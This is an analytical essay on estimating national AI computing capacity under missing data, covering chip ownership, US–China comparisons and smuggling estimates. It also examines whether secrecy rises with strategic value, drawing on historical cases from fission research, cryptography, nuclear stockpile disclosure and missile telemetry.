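Spending and chip data are more useful for showing when a compute trend can't continue. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, while training compute is growing 5 times a year. If a company's stock of chips and its largest run grew at those rates, the share of its chips used in that run would have to double every year, assuming run length and chip efficiency stayed the same. A company that used a tenth of its chips for its largest run would need all of them in a little over three years.

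## Measuring national AI capacity with missing figures

Missing figures distort forecasts and comparisons between countries. American officials want to know how far China trails, and governments of smaller countries want to know whether they have enough computing power of their own. The answers depend on which chips count as a country's and how many of them outsiders can find.

### Whose chips count

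A country's AI capacity can mean the compute used to train its developers' models, the chips within its borders, the chips its companies own or rent anywhere in the world, or the chips its government could direct. These measures can differ widely because a chip's owner, its user and the data center that houses it are often in different countries. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

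Suppose three countries have 550,000 H100-equivalents between them. Country A hosts 300,000, but companies from country B own 200,000 of those. B's companies own another 150,000 at home. Country C's companies own 100,000 at home, and its AI developers rent 200,000 more from B's companies.

| Country | Chips on its soil | Chips its companies own | Chips its companies use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
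| B | 150,000 | 350,000 | 150,000 |
| C | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

Country A ranks first by where the chips are located, B by who owns them and C by who uses them. Government control is harder to score because two governments may have some control over the same chips. A's government could cut the power to every machine on its soil, and B's could order its companies to stop serving C. Counting only machines that the public sector owns would give much smaller numbers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that governments and universities owned about 15% of the computing power in a worldwide dataset, and companies about 80%.

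### World totals and national shares

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The figure comes from Epoch AI's data on chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These estimates are based on revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and Stanford HAI warns that they show broad trends, not exact counts.

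A few months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million for the same date. The earlier figure was probably incomplete, because the total in Stanford HAI's chart rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only half a million in the fourth, and nobody reported a collapse in chip sales. Both totals count chips sold, including some not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The world's stock roughly tripled during 2025, so a six-month-old national figure can be badly out of date.

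When compute figures are missing, researchers need other evidence to find out which country has the chips. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, the Top500 list and Epoch AI's records of large models to compile a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They included a machine if, when it started running, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

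In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the performance in this dataset and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. The same paper gives the United States 850,000 H100-equivalents and China 110,000, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. The percentages use 16-bit arithmetic, the format in which most developers trained their models in those years. For H100-equivalents, Pilz and colleagues divided each chip's speed in the least precise format it supports by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. A chip that cannot do 8-bit work therefore counts as half as many H100s as it would in a 16-bit comparison. Compared in 16-bit arithmetic, the Chinese machines would match about 190,000 H100s.

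Later work by Epoch AI uses other evidence. Its study of chip owners found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a study of customs records and domestic production, which found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

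| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers found, 16-bit speed, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | 5 |
| The same machines in H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 8 |
| Customs and production records since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Number of data centers, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | 12 |

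The last row, which counts data centers, is the least useful. It would put China fourth, behind Germany with 529 and the United Kingdom with 523, but Stanford HAI cautions that the count ignores the size and computing power of each building. The count also looks too low for China. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023. If that is right, China had more large data centers in 2023 than the international count found there in total two years later, and it would rank second.

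### China's official totals

Converting China's official total of 2,592 exaflops for September 2026 into a number of H100s requires knowing the precision of the arithmetic it refers to, because an H100's speed depends on that precision. If the total refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 2.6 million H100s. In 8-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.3 million. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about fifteen times more slowly than 16-bit, it would equal 39 million, nearly twice Epoch AI's total for the whole world nine months earlier.

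The 32-bit reading of that total is therefore hard to believe, but China has used 32-bit for another figure. According to Hanso, a national program to build data centers in the country's west aimed to raise capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, measured in 32-bit. That would take about 4.5 million H100s, compared with 300,000 if the figure were in 16-bit. A chart of the two official figures would show capacity growing almost ninefold, though much of the increase might come from the change of format.

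An official total may also include ordinary processors, which do 32-bit arithmetic reasonably well but are a poor choice for training large models. Rated speed also overstates what Chinese AI chips can do in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A usable conversion would need the mix of chips and the number format behind the total. Without them, both the 2.6 million and 1.3 million figures look plausible next to outside estimates of Chinese capacity.

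### Models and machines have opposite gaps

Comparing countries by the compute used to train their models avoids the problem of locating chips, but most of the missing figures are for American models. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but says this "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because the American models' compute has not been directly reported.

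The size of the gap between the US and China depends heavily on whether you accept an outside estimate. Meta published the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, which was about eleven times that of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 150 times DeepSeek-V3's total. Neither ratio is a proper national comparison, because DeepSeek-V3 was not necessarily China's largest model, and the larger ratio also relies on xAI's vague remarks about its training.

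Many leading Chinese models are easier to measure than their American rivals because they are open-weight. Outsiders can calculate DeepSeek-V3's training compute from published figures, whereas the highest plausible estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than 40 times the lowest. Chinese hardware is harder to measure because its owners disclose much less than American companies, which file accounts, apply for building permits and tell investors about their data centers. A comparison that used only well-documented models would therefore overstate China's relative capacity, and one that used only well-documented hardware would understate it.

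The United States and China look much closer when compared by number of models instead of compute. Stanford HAI's chapter lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while its web summary lists 59 and 35. Both ratios are about 1.7 to 1, far below any of the capacity ratios.

### When coverage is unequal

A dataset that misses most of the world's chips can still give the right ratio between two countries, provided it misses the same share of each. When it doesn't, the ratio needs a correction:

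true ratio = observed ratio × (coverage of the second country ÷ coverage of the first)

Suppose a dataset measures AI capacity in chips and lists 500,000 in one country and 100,000 in another, a ratio of 5 to 1. If it covers 30% of the first country's chips but only 10% of the second's, the true totals are about 1.67 million and 1 million, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. If the coverage rates were swapped, the true ratio would be 15 to 1.

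Pilz and colleagues give figures of 850,000 H100-equivalents for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of nearly 8. If their data covered 20% of US capacity and 10% of China's, the actual ratio would be just under 4. If those coverage rates were reversed, it would be about 15. They believe their national shares are broadly representative and say they checked them against other data. The customs study's ratio of about 7 gives those shares some support, although it covers a different period and Epoch AI worked on both studies.

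The Federal Reserve (2026) is more cautious with Epoch AI's data. In its chart of computing capacity, it treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's data are opaque. It omits China from a second chart, which shows capacity planned through 2030, because too little is known. A reader who glanced at the second chart might think that China had no plans to add capacity.

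Unequal coverage can also create false trends. In Pilz and colleagues' data, China's share rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. They are unsure whether the rise was real. An obvious explanation for the fall is that the United States began restricting advanced chips in October 2022 while American companies were buying them in enormous numbers. But the chart would look much the same if Chinese owners had stopped announcing their machines. Pilz and colleagues think owners may have become more secretive, but not in a way that affected the dataset's coverage.

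Readers cannot easily check that judgment. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong, but the paper omits their method and any details that would identify the machines. Pilz and colleagues explain that Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had lost information or begun serving malware. They offer the method on request. Withholding these details is a sensible way to protect sources, but it makes the data on China and Hong Kong, which most needs checking, the hardest part of the dataset to check.

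Coverage has since improved. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a newer database of sites that covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power by September 2026. Readers cannot infer from this worldwide figure how much of China's computing power the database covers.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smuggling moves chips from one country's total to another's but doesn't change the world total, because the manufacturer still records the sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

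Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half came from one case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Epoch AI then discounted allegations that might be false and scaled up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000.

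The number of undetected diverted chips is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI thought that between 10 and 80% of diverted chips had been detected. If all the known allegations were true, 80% detection would imply a total of 375,000 diverted chips, and 10% would imply 3 million. Estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk overlap with Epoch AI's. They are weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the black market.

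Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, because customs officers can classify the same goods differently. The figures also cover only one route, so they cannot establish the total amount smuggled. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

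Judging by Epoch AI's comparisons, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, or about 6% of the world total. Adding the central smuggling estimate raises the share to 9%, and adding the top of the range raises it to 14%. Even at 14%, the five American companies would own five times as much computing capacity as China.

Foreign rental causes a different error because the chips stay where the records place them, but a developer from another country uses them. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, the engineers' company had earlier signed its rental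 contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the data center later asked it to register in Malaysia instead.

A dataset based on location would assign those servers to Malaysia, and the customer records would list a Singaporean or Malaysian company, though the finished model would be Chinese. Such rental is generally legal under American export controls, subject to checks on the user and the purpose, so prosecutors have little reason to investigate it and there are few court cases to count. Epoch AI leaves it out of both its ownership and its smuggling estimates. China's access to computing power is therefore larger than either figure, and none of these studies estimates by how much.

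### What a wrong number costs

Export-control officials need these figures most directly. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that recent American policy on licenses for Nvidia's H200 requires evidence that sales to China won't reduce the chip-making capacity available to American customers. To judge whether a sale is wise, officials also need to know how much computing power China already has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

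An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so three million H200s would triple China's capacity if smugglers had brought in 290,000 H100-equivalents, but only double it if they had brought in 1.6 million. An official who underestimates China's stock could overstate the effect of a license and might also miss that enforcement is failing. One who overestimates it might decide that the controls have already failed and give up a real advantage. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) treats the evidence of smuggling as a reason for better enforcement, but others could see it as a reason to drop the controls.

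Investment planners can also spend too much or too little. A government that overestimates a rival's capacity may subsidize data centers that have no customers. One that counts foreign-owned chips on its soil as its own may underinvest, then find during a shortage that the owners have promised the capacity to someone else.

Negotiators of a compute limit would have the least room for error in these estimates. Suppose two countries agreed to stay below 2 million H100-equivalents each, and one had 600,000 that the other didn't know about. It could exceed the limit by 30% while appearing to comply. If the other country instead overestimated its rival's stock by 600,000, it might demand cuts that an honest government could not make, and take the refusal as proof of cheating.

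### Whether chip sales make secrecy useless

National secrecy arguably no longer hides much about AI capacity. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power and reports its sales to investors every quarter. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Analysts can therefore estimate the world total without asking any government. If they also know roughly how much the United States and its allies have bought, China can have no more than the remainder.

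This works fairly well for imported chips. China cannot be hiding a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, because manufacturers did not sell enough chips to leave that many unaccounted for. But the remainder is an unreliable estimate for a country with a small share of the total. If analysts overestimated the American share of a 20-million total by five percentage points, the remainder would be a million H100-equivalents too low, an error almost as large as the number China had acquired legally or made itself.

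Chip sales data are also a poor guide to how chips are used, and use is easier to hide than the chips. Epoch AI stresses that its figures on chip ownership do not track who runs the chips.

Domestic production weakens the case further. By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia, at least nominally, as the main source of new AI computing power in China. Its chips do not pass through customs, and unlike Nvidia, it has no public shareholders to report to. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only the five largest designers. Huawei is the only Chinese company among them, so the dataset omits the output of smaller Chinese designers.

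Uncertainty about Huawei's output has little effect on estimates of the world's total AI computing power, but it can have a large effect on estimates of China's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Suppose Nvidia ships 15 million H100-equivalents in a year and Huawei ships 600,000, but outsiders estimate Huawei's figure at 900,000. The error of 300,000 equals 2% of Nvidia's output but 15% of a Chinese stock of 2 million.

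Outsiders can still narrow their estimates by tracking parts that China struggles to make, mainly high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough that they don't sit idle. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. This gives a useful upper limit, but Epoch AI also expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly by 2028. As it grows, more of the evidence will be inside Chinese factories instead of in foreign companies' accounts.

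Data center buildings will remain visible even when compute figures are missing, so analysts can use them to estimate capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment, that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts. The largest American site, Colossus 2, has about fourteen times as much computing power. The Horinger estimate depends on knowing that the site uses Huawei chips, which need more electricity than H100s for the same work. An analyst who assumed the cooling equipment served H100s would have estimated about 117,000 of them, or 44% more.

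## Whether reporting falls as strategic value rises

AI developers published their training compute when few people outside research cared about it. Most of the leading developers stopped once rivals and lawmakers began to care. China's biggest supercomputers disappeared from the Top500 as American sanctions accumulated. Both cases suggest that organizations report less about a technology as its strategic value rises. Other technologies, some with records going back decades, can help test whether this is a general rule.

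The weaker claim is that a government or company becomes less likely to publish a compute figure when a rival could gain more by knowing it, or when it could itself gain more by hiding it. The stronger claim is that strategic value is the main reason reporting stops. Testing either claim requires evidence of strategic value other than the secrecy itself, because if analysts took secrecy as proof that a figure was valuable, no case could count against the claim.

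### Methods and quantities

An organization can withhold a method (how to do something) or a quantity (how much of something it has). The design of a bomb is a method, and the number of bombs in an arsenal is a quantity. A rival can put a method to use, but can only decide how to respond to a quantity. Some numbers belong with methods. For example, the rate at which carbon absorbs neutrons is the same in every laboratory, and physicists in 1940 could have used it to choose a material for building a reactor.

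Methods are usually harder to keep secret because several laboratories can discover the same one. If each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that none of them publishes is 59% with five laboratories and 35% with ten. A government's warhead total has only one official source, so everyone else has to estimate or steal it.

A training-compute total is mainly a quantity, so figures for warheads and plutonium are closer precedents than unpublished research papers. But publishing a total next to a model's test scores is also a little like disclosing a method, because rivals can learn from it what that much compute can achieve.

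### Fission research, 1939 to 1945

In early 1939, physicists realized that a splitting uranium nucleus might release enough neutrons to split others and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried for years about a weapon based on such a reaction. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few friendly countries. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened when Szilard tried again.

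On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a competing group in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a more tentative letter, which raised the possibility of secrecy and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. When weeks passed without a cable, the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

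That spring, Szilard and his friends won over leading British physicists, a laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. Joliot refused in early April. According to Weart, he believed in open science and did not expect everyone to keep such a pact. He also feared that a group that held back would lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had made it look as if the Americans had already released the main result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

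On 22 April the French group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true number is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research followed. The information had become much more valuable, but it still became public because one of the few groups that had it refused to withhold it.

The second attempt, in the spring of 1940, succeeded. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used a committee of the National Research Council to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated the others privately. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, which addressed physicists' fear of losing credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. As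 Germany was defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the physics laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

At Columbia University, Enrico Fermi had already lost his temper with Szilard but agreed to keep a measurement secret. It showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use carbon to slow neutrons down. German physicists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

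In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through foreign journals and noticed that papers on fission had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to do the same. The silence was informative, as it is when economists treat silence as a signal, because he knew that physicists had recently had plenty to publish. But Stalin's government did not depend on him for the news. Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had reported on British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941.

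A missing compute total reveals much less than the absence of fission papers that Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942. The leading AI companies are already known to train very large models, and their totals have been missing for years. A sudden change would be more revealing, for example if every Chinese developer stopped publishing token counts in the same month.

The United States then published a great deal when nuclear information was most valuable. It released the Smyth Report on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives several reasons for the release. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb and that the Soviets could learn most of the report's contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear what former project workers could and could not discuss. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared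 that uncontrolled leaks would start a fight among scientists that would end up in Congress.

The report left out the most technical secrets but helped the Soviets anyway. They used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for new engineers, and filled some of the gaps with information from spies. It also showed them how large the American effort had been. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks Groves's critics were mostly right to worry about how much time these general outlines would save. So disclosing a quantity can help a rival even without the method, because it shows how much effort is enough.

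After the Smyth Report came out, there was little reason to withhold the physicists' older papers. According to APS News (2024), the editor of the *Physical Review* asked a government adviser after the war about printing papers on plutonium, which in his view contained only what the report had already indicated. The adviser replied that neither the authors nor the editor had a legal duty to consult anyone.

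### Cryptography from the 1970s

Cryptography is the clearest case against the strong form of the claim. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had a strong reason to want that to continue, since it read other countries' messages. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical system based on related ideas.

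The NSA had little success in restraining this work. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing such research might break arms-export rules. The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications but lifted them after protests. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked universities for a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that in 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not order them. Some researchers took part, but the arrangement did little to slow the field, which soon had its own conferences and an international association.

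Breit's voluntary review had worked in 1940, when most physicists feared a German bomb and a small group could reach nearly everyone whose work mattered. Cryptographers in 1981 were not working in wartime. They needed no uranium or special machines, so the agency had no scarce material to control, and a colleague abroad could publish what an American held back. Independent discovery also weakened secrecy. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found the main ideas behind both inventions by the mid-1970s and kept them secret until 1997, when the public versions were already in use around the world.

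Publication also made the methods more useful to the people who published them. Banks and software companies want a cipher that many experts have tried and failed to break, so the cipher has to be public. From 1997 the US government used an open international competition to choose its new standard cipher. The NSA, however, still does not publish how much computing power it has or which ciphers it can break.

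### Warhead totals

The U.S. government controls the size of its nuclear stockpile, and officials have decided many times whether to publish it. In 1993 the Energy Department released totals up to 1961. In May 2010 the Defense Department's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* added the totals for every year up to 2009. The stockpile had peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to 5,113 by 2009.

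U.S. officials hoped other countries would follow them in disclosing nuclear stockpile totals and that openness would help later arms-control talks. But at the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing on Declassification of U.S. Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), they declined to say how many tactical weapons were in Europe or which types the total included. They also said Russia had not received such totals in earlier talks, because past treaties had mainly counted missiles, submarines and bombers.

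The table shows the main decisions that followed, along with the earlier estimates by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that tracks nuclear arsenals.

| Decision | Official total | FAS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010: released | 5,113 (September 2009) | 5,200 |
| Before 2014: refused | | |
| April 2014: released | 4,804 (September 2013) | 4,650 |
| 2018: released | 3,822 (September 2017) | |
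| April 2019: refused | | |
| October 2021: released | 3,750 (September 2020) | |
| 2023 and February 2024: refused | | |
| July 2024: released | 3,748 (September 2023) | 3,708 |

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Energy and Defense departments must both agree to a release. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*, reports that the Pentagon blocked one in 2019, although the Energy Department had no objection. An official told him that American openness had not made Russia more open, and that the Pentagon wanted more openness from China too. Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* lists other possible motives, including hostility to anything President Obama had done and a secret increase in the stockpile. Its author doubted that there had been an increase, and later releases support him, showing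 a lower total in 2020 than in 2017.

Strategic value does not explain the later reversals well. The Biden administration restored disclosure in 2021 and stopped again in 2022. *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), suggests that the decision to stop was probably a reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That fits the claim, but the same administration released the figures in July 2024, five months after its last refusal, while the war continued and China's arsenal was still growing. A letter FAS sent to the president in March arguing for release may have helped.

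Outsiders' estimates of the total were within about 3% of the official figure each time. Aftergood concludes that it was never much of a secret, though classifying it kept officials from discussing it in public. The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, at least for 2023, because repeating the official total for 2020 would have been off by only two warheads, while the estimate by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was off by 40. Outsiders did much worse with retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. FAS had estimated 1,336, but its *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* puts the actual number at about 2,000 and attributes the difference to an unexpected slowdown in dismantlement.

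In 2021, Britain stopped publishing some figures on its nuclear weapons but kept its warhead limit public. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* dropped a plan to cut the maximum stockpile from 225 warheads to 180 and instead raised the maximum to 260. It also ended publication of the operational stockpile and the numbers of deployed warheads and missiles, on the grounds that ambiguity complicates an aggressor's calculations. A comment published by BASIC, a British think tank, describes the change as a veil of secrecy that would let policy shift without publicity. Both descriptions could be accurate. FCDO (2021), the British foreign ministry, stressed that the 260 limit was a ceiling and not the actual stockpile. In January 2022, Kristensen and Korda still estimated the stockpile at about 225 warheads, partly from conversations with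 British officials.

France went further on 2 March 2026, when President Macron ordered an increase in warheads and announced that France would no longer publish figures for its arsenal. According to European Pravda's *Macron* (2026), he wanted "to put an end to any speculation", but without published figures outsiders can do little except speculate. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* gives a more convincing reason, that France wants adversaries to be less certain of what they face.

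Britain and France both stopped publishing warhead figures when they decided to have more warheads, while the United States used its 2010 and 2014 releases to highlight reductions of 84% and 85% from the peak. Governments may prefer to publish numbers that make them look good. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits all three to work toward disarmament, so a rising total is awkward. The American refusal to publish in 2019 doesn't fit this explanation, because the stockpile was stable or slightly shrinking.

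### China's civil plutonium

In the 1990s, China and eight other countries agreed to voluntary guidelines under which they would tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) each year how much civil plutonium they held. The IAEA circulated China's figures for the end of 2016 in *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017). They showed 40.9 kilograms of separated plutonium, up from 25.4 a year earlier, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2016 civilian plutonium reports submitted to IAEA* (2017). China had still not submitted its next report by December 2019, according to the Panel's *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018), and has apparently published none since.

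There is evidence, apart from the end of reporting itself, that plutonium's strategic value to China was rising. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, describes plutonium as the bottleneck in Chinese warhead production and notes that China began expanding its plutonium capacity shortly before it stopped reporting. The last declared stock would have been enough for only about ten warheads at 4 kilograms each, so the figure mattered mainly as a sign of what might follow. Outsiders can use satellites to watch reactors and reprocessing plants and estimate their maximum output, but they can't see how much plutonium the plants actually separate.

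The amount of plutonium a country holds does not predict whether it reports. For 2017, France declared 65.4 tons of its own plutonium and the United States 49.4 tons, each over a thousand times China's last figure. Neither country needed civil plutonium to build a larger arsenal, and the American total was unchanged from the year before, so publishing it revealed nothing new. China's figure had just risen by 60% and could have been about to rise much further.

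The motive is still unknown. Al Jazeera's *Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery* reports that four Chinese government bodies did not answer its questions about why the declarations had stopped. The agency responsible may have wanted to hide military plans or avoid questions about a civil program, or it may have lost interest in voluntary declarations that it could stop without penalty.

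### Missile-test telemetry

During a test flight, a missile radios telemetry to the ground, which includes measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use. During the Cold War, the United States recorded Soviet telemetry at listening stations and used it to estimate how far a missile could fly, how much it could carry and how many warheads it could release. The Soviet Union began encrypting some of its telemetry in the 1970s.

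The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned encryption of telemetry when it impeded verification. That wording let each side judge for itself what the other needed to know. The United States never ratified SALT II, and the Reagan administration later accused the Soviets of violating the encryption ban. The much stricter START I treaty, which the two countries signed in 1991, required each side, with limited exceptions, to broadcast its telemetry unencrypted and to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them.

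Disclosure then shrank in stages. START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, required the two sides to exchange telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. Each side chose which of its own launches to share. New START did not limit how much a missile could carry, so inspectors had less need for the data. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and that June the United States announced it would stop providing telemetry too.

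Publication of deployed warhead numbers stopped at about the same time. The last American total was 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, as of March 2023 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, 2026). New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Under a separate 1988 agreement, the two countries announce ballistic missile launches in advance, but the agreement does not cover the measurements a missile takes in flight. Each side can still follow tests with its own radars and satellites, which show where a missile goes but reveal less about how it works.

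Under START I, two rivals gave each other information of great military value because each received the same in return and both wanted the treaty to work. The easing of the Cold War also helped. The data went to the other government, not to the public, so the arrangement was closer to confidential reporting than to publication.

### Testing the claim

The next table compares changes in strategic value with changes in reporting. The middle column involves some judgment, especially for the American warhead decisions, where the world situation is a proxy for the strategic value of the figure itself.

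| Episode | Strategic value | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Fission research, spring 1939 | Rising | Continued |
| Fission research, 1940 | Rising | Fell |
| Smyth Report, 1945 | High | Rose |
| Soviet telemetry, 1970s | High | Fell |
| Cryptography after 1976 | Rising | Rose |
| START I telemetry | Falling | Rose |
| US warheads, 2010 | Lower than in the Cold War | Rose |
| Chinese plutonium after 2016 | Rising | Fell |
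| US warheads, 2019 and 2022 | Rising | Fell |
| British warheads, 2021 | Rising | Fell in part |
| US warheads, 2021 and 2024 | Rising or high | Rose |
| French warheads, 2026 | Rising | Fell |

Reporting fell only when strategic value was high or rising, which supports the modest claim. But reporting continued or rose in several episodes when value was high or rising, so value alone is a poor predictor of whether reporting falls. Counting rows wouldn't settle the matter, since someone else could divide the same history into twice or half as many episodes.

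The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because historians tend to write about secrets that mattered. Suppose there are 100 regular publications of technical figures. Half of the figures become strategically valuable, and publication stops for ten in each half, so strategic value has no effect. If historians write about nine of the ten valuable figures that disappeared but only two of the ten others, nine of the eleven known stoppages (82%) will have followed a rise in strategic value. A fair test would begin with a list of publications drawn up before anyone knew which would stop, and nobody seems to have made one. The repeated decisions about American warheads avoid part of this problem because they include releases as well as refusals, but strategic value explains them less well than it explains the other cases.

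Commercial interest can favor disclosure or secrecy, depending on whether the holder of a result earns more from being known to have it or from being the only one who has it. Joliot published partly because he needed credit to raise money for nuclear power, while OpenAI cited competition when it withheld GPT-4's details.

Embarrassment and domestic politics also affect when reporting falls. In July 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* reported that the agency responsible for American warheads had blacked out an entire unclassified summary of a study on how plutonium ages. The agency often cites aging plutonium to justify its spending on new warhead parts. Both foreign rivals and the members of Congress who vote on the budget might learn something from the summary. Strategic value is also a convenient excuse for secrecy, because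 outsiders can seldom check whether disclosure would help an enemy.

### How far the precedents apply to compute

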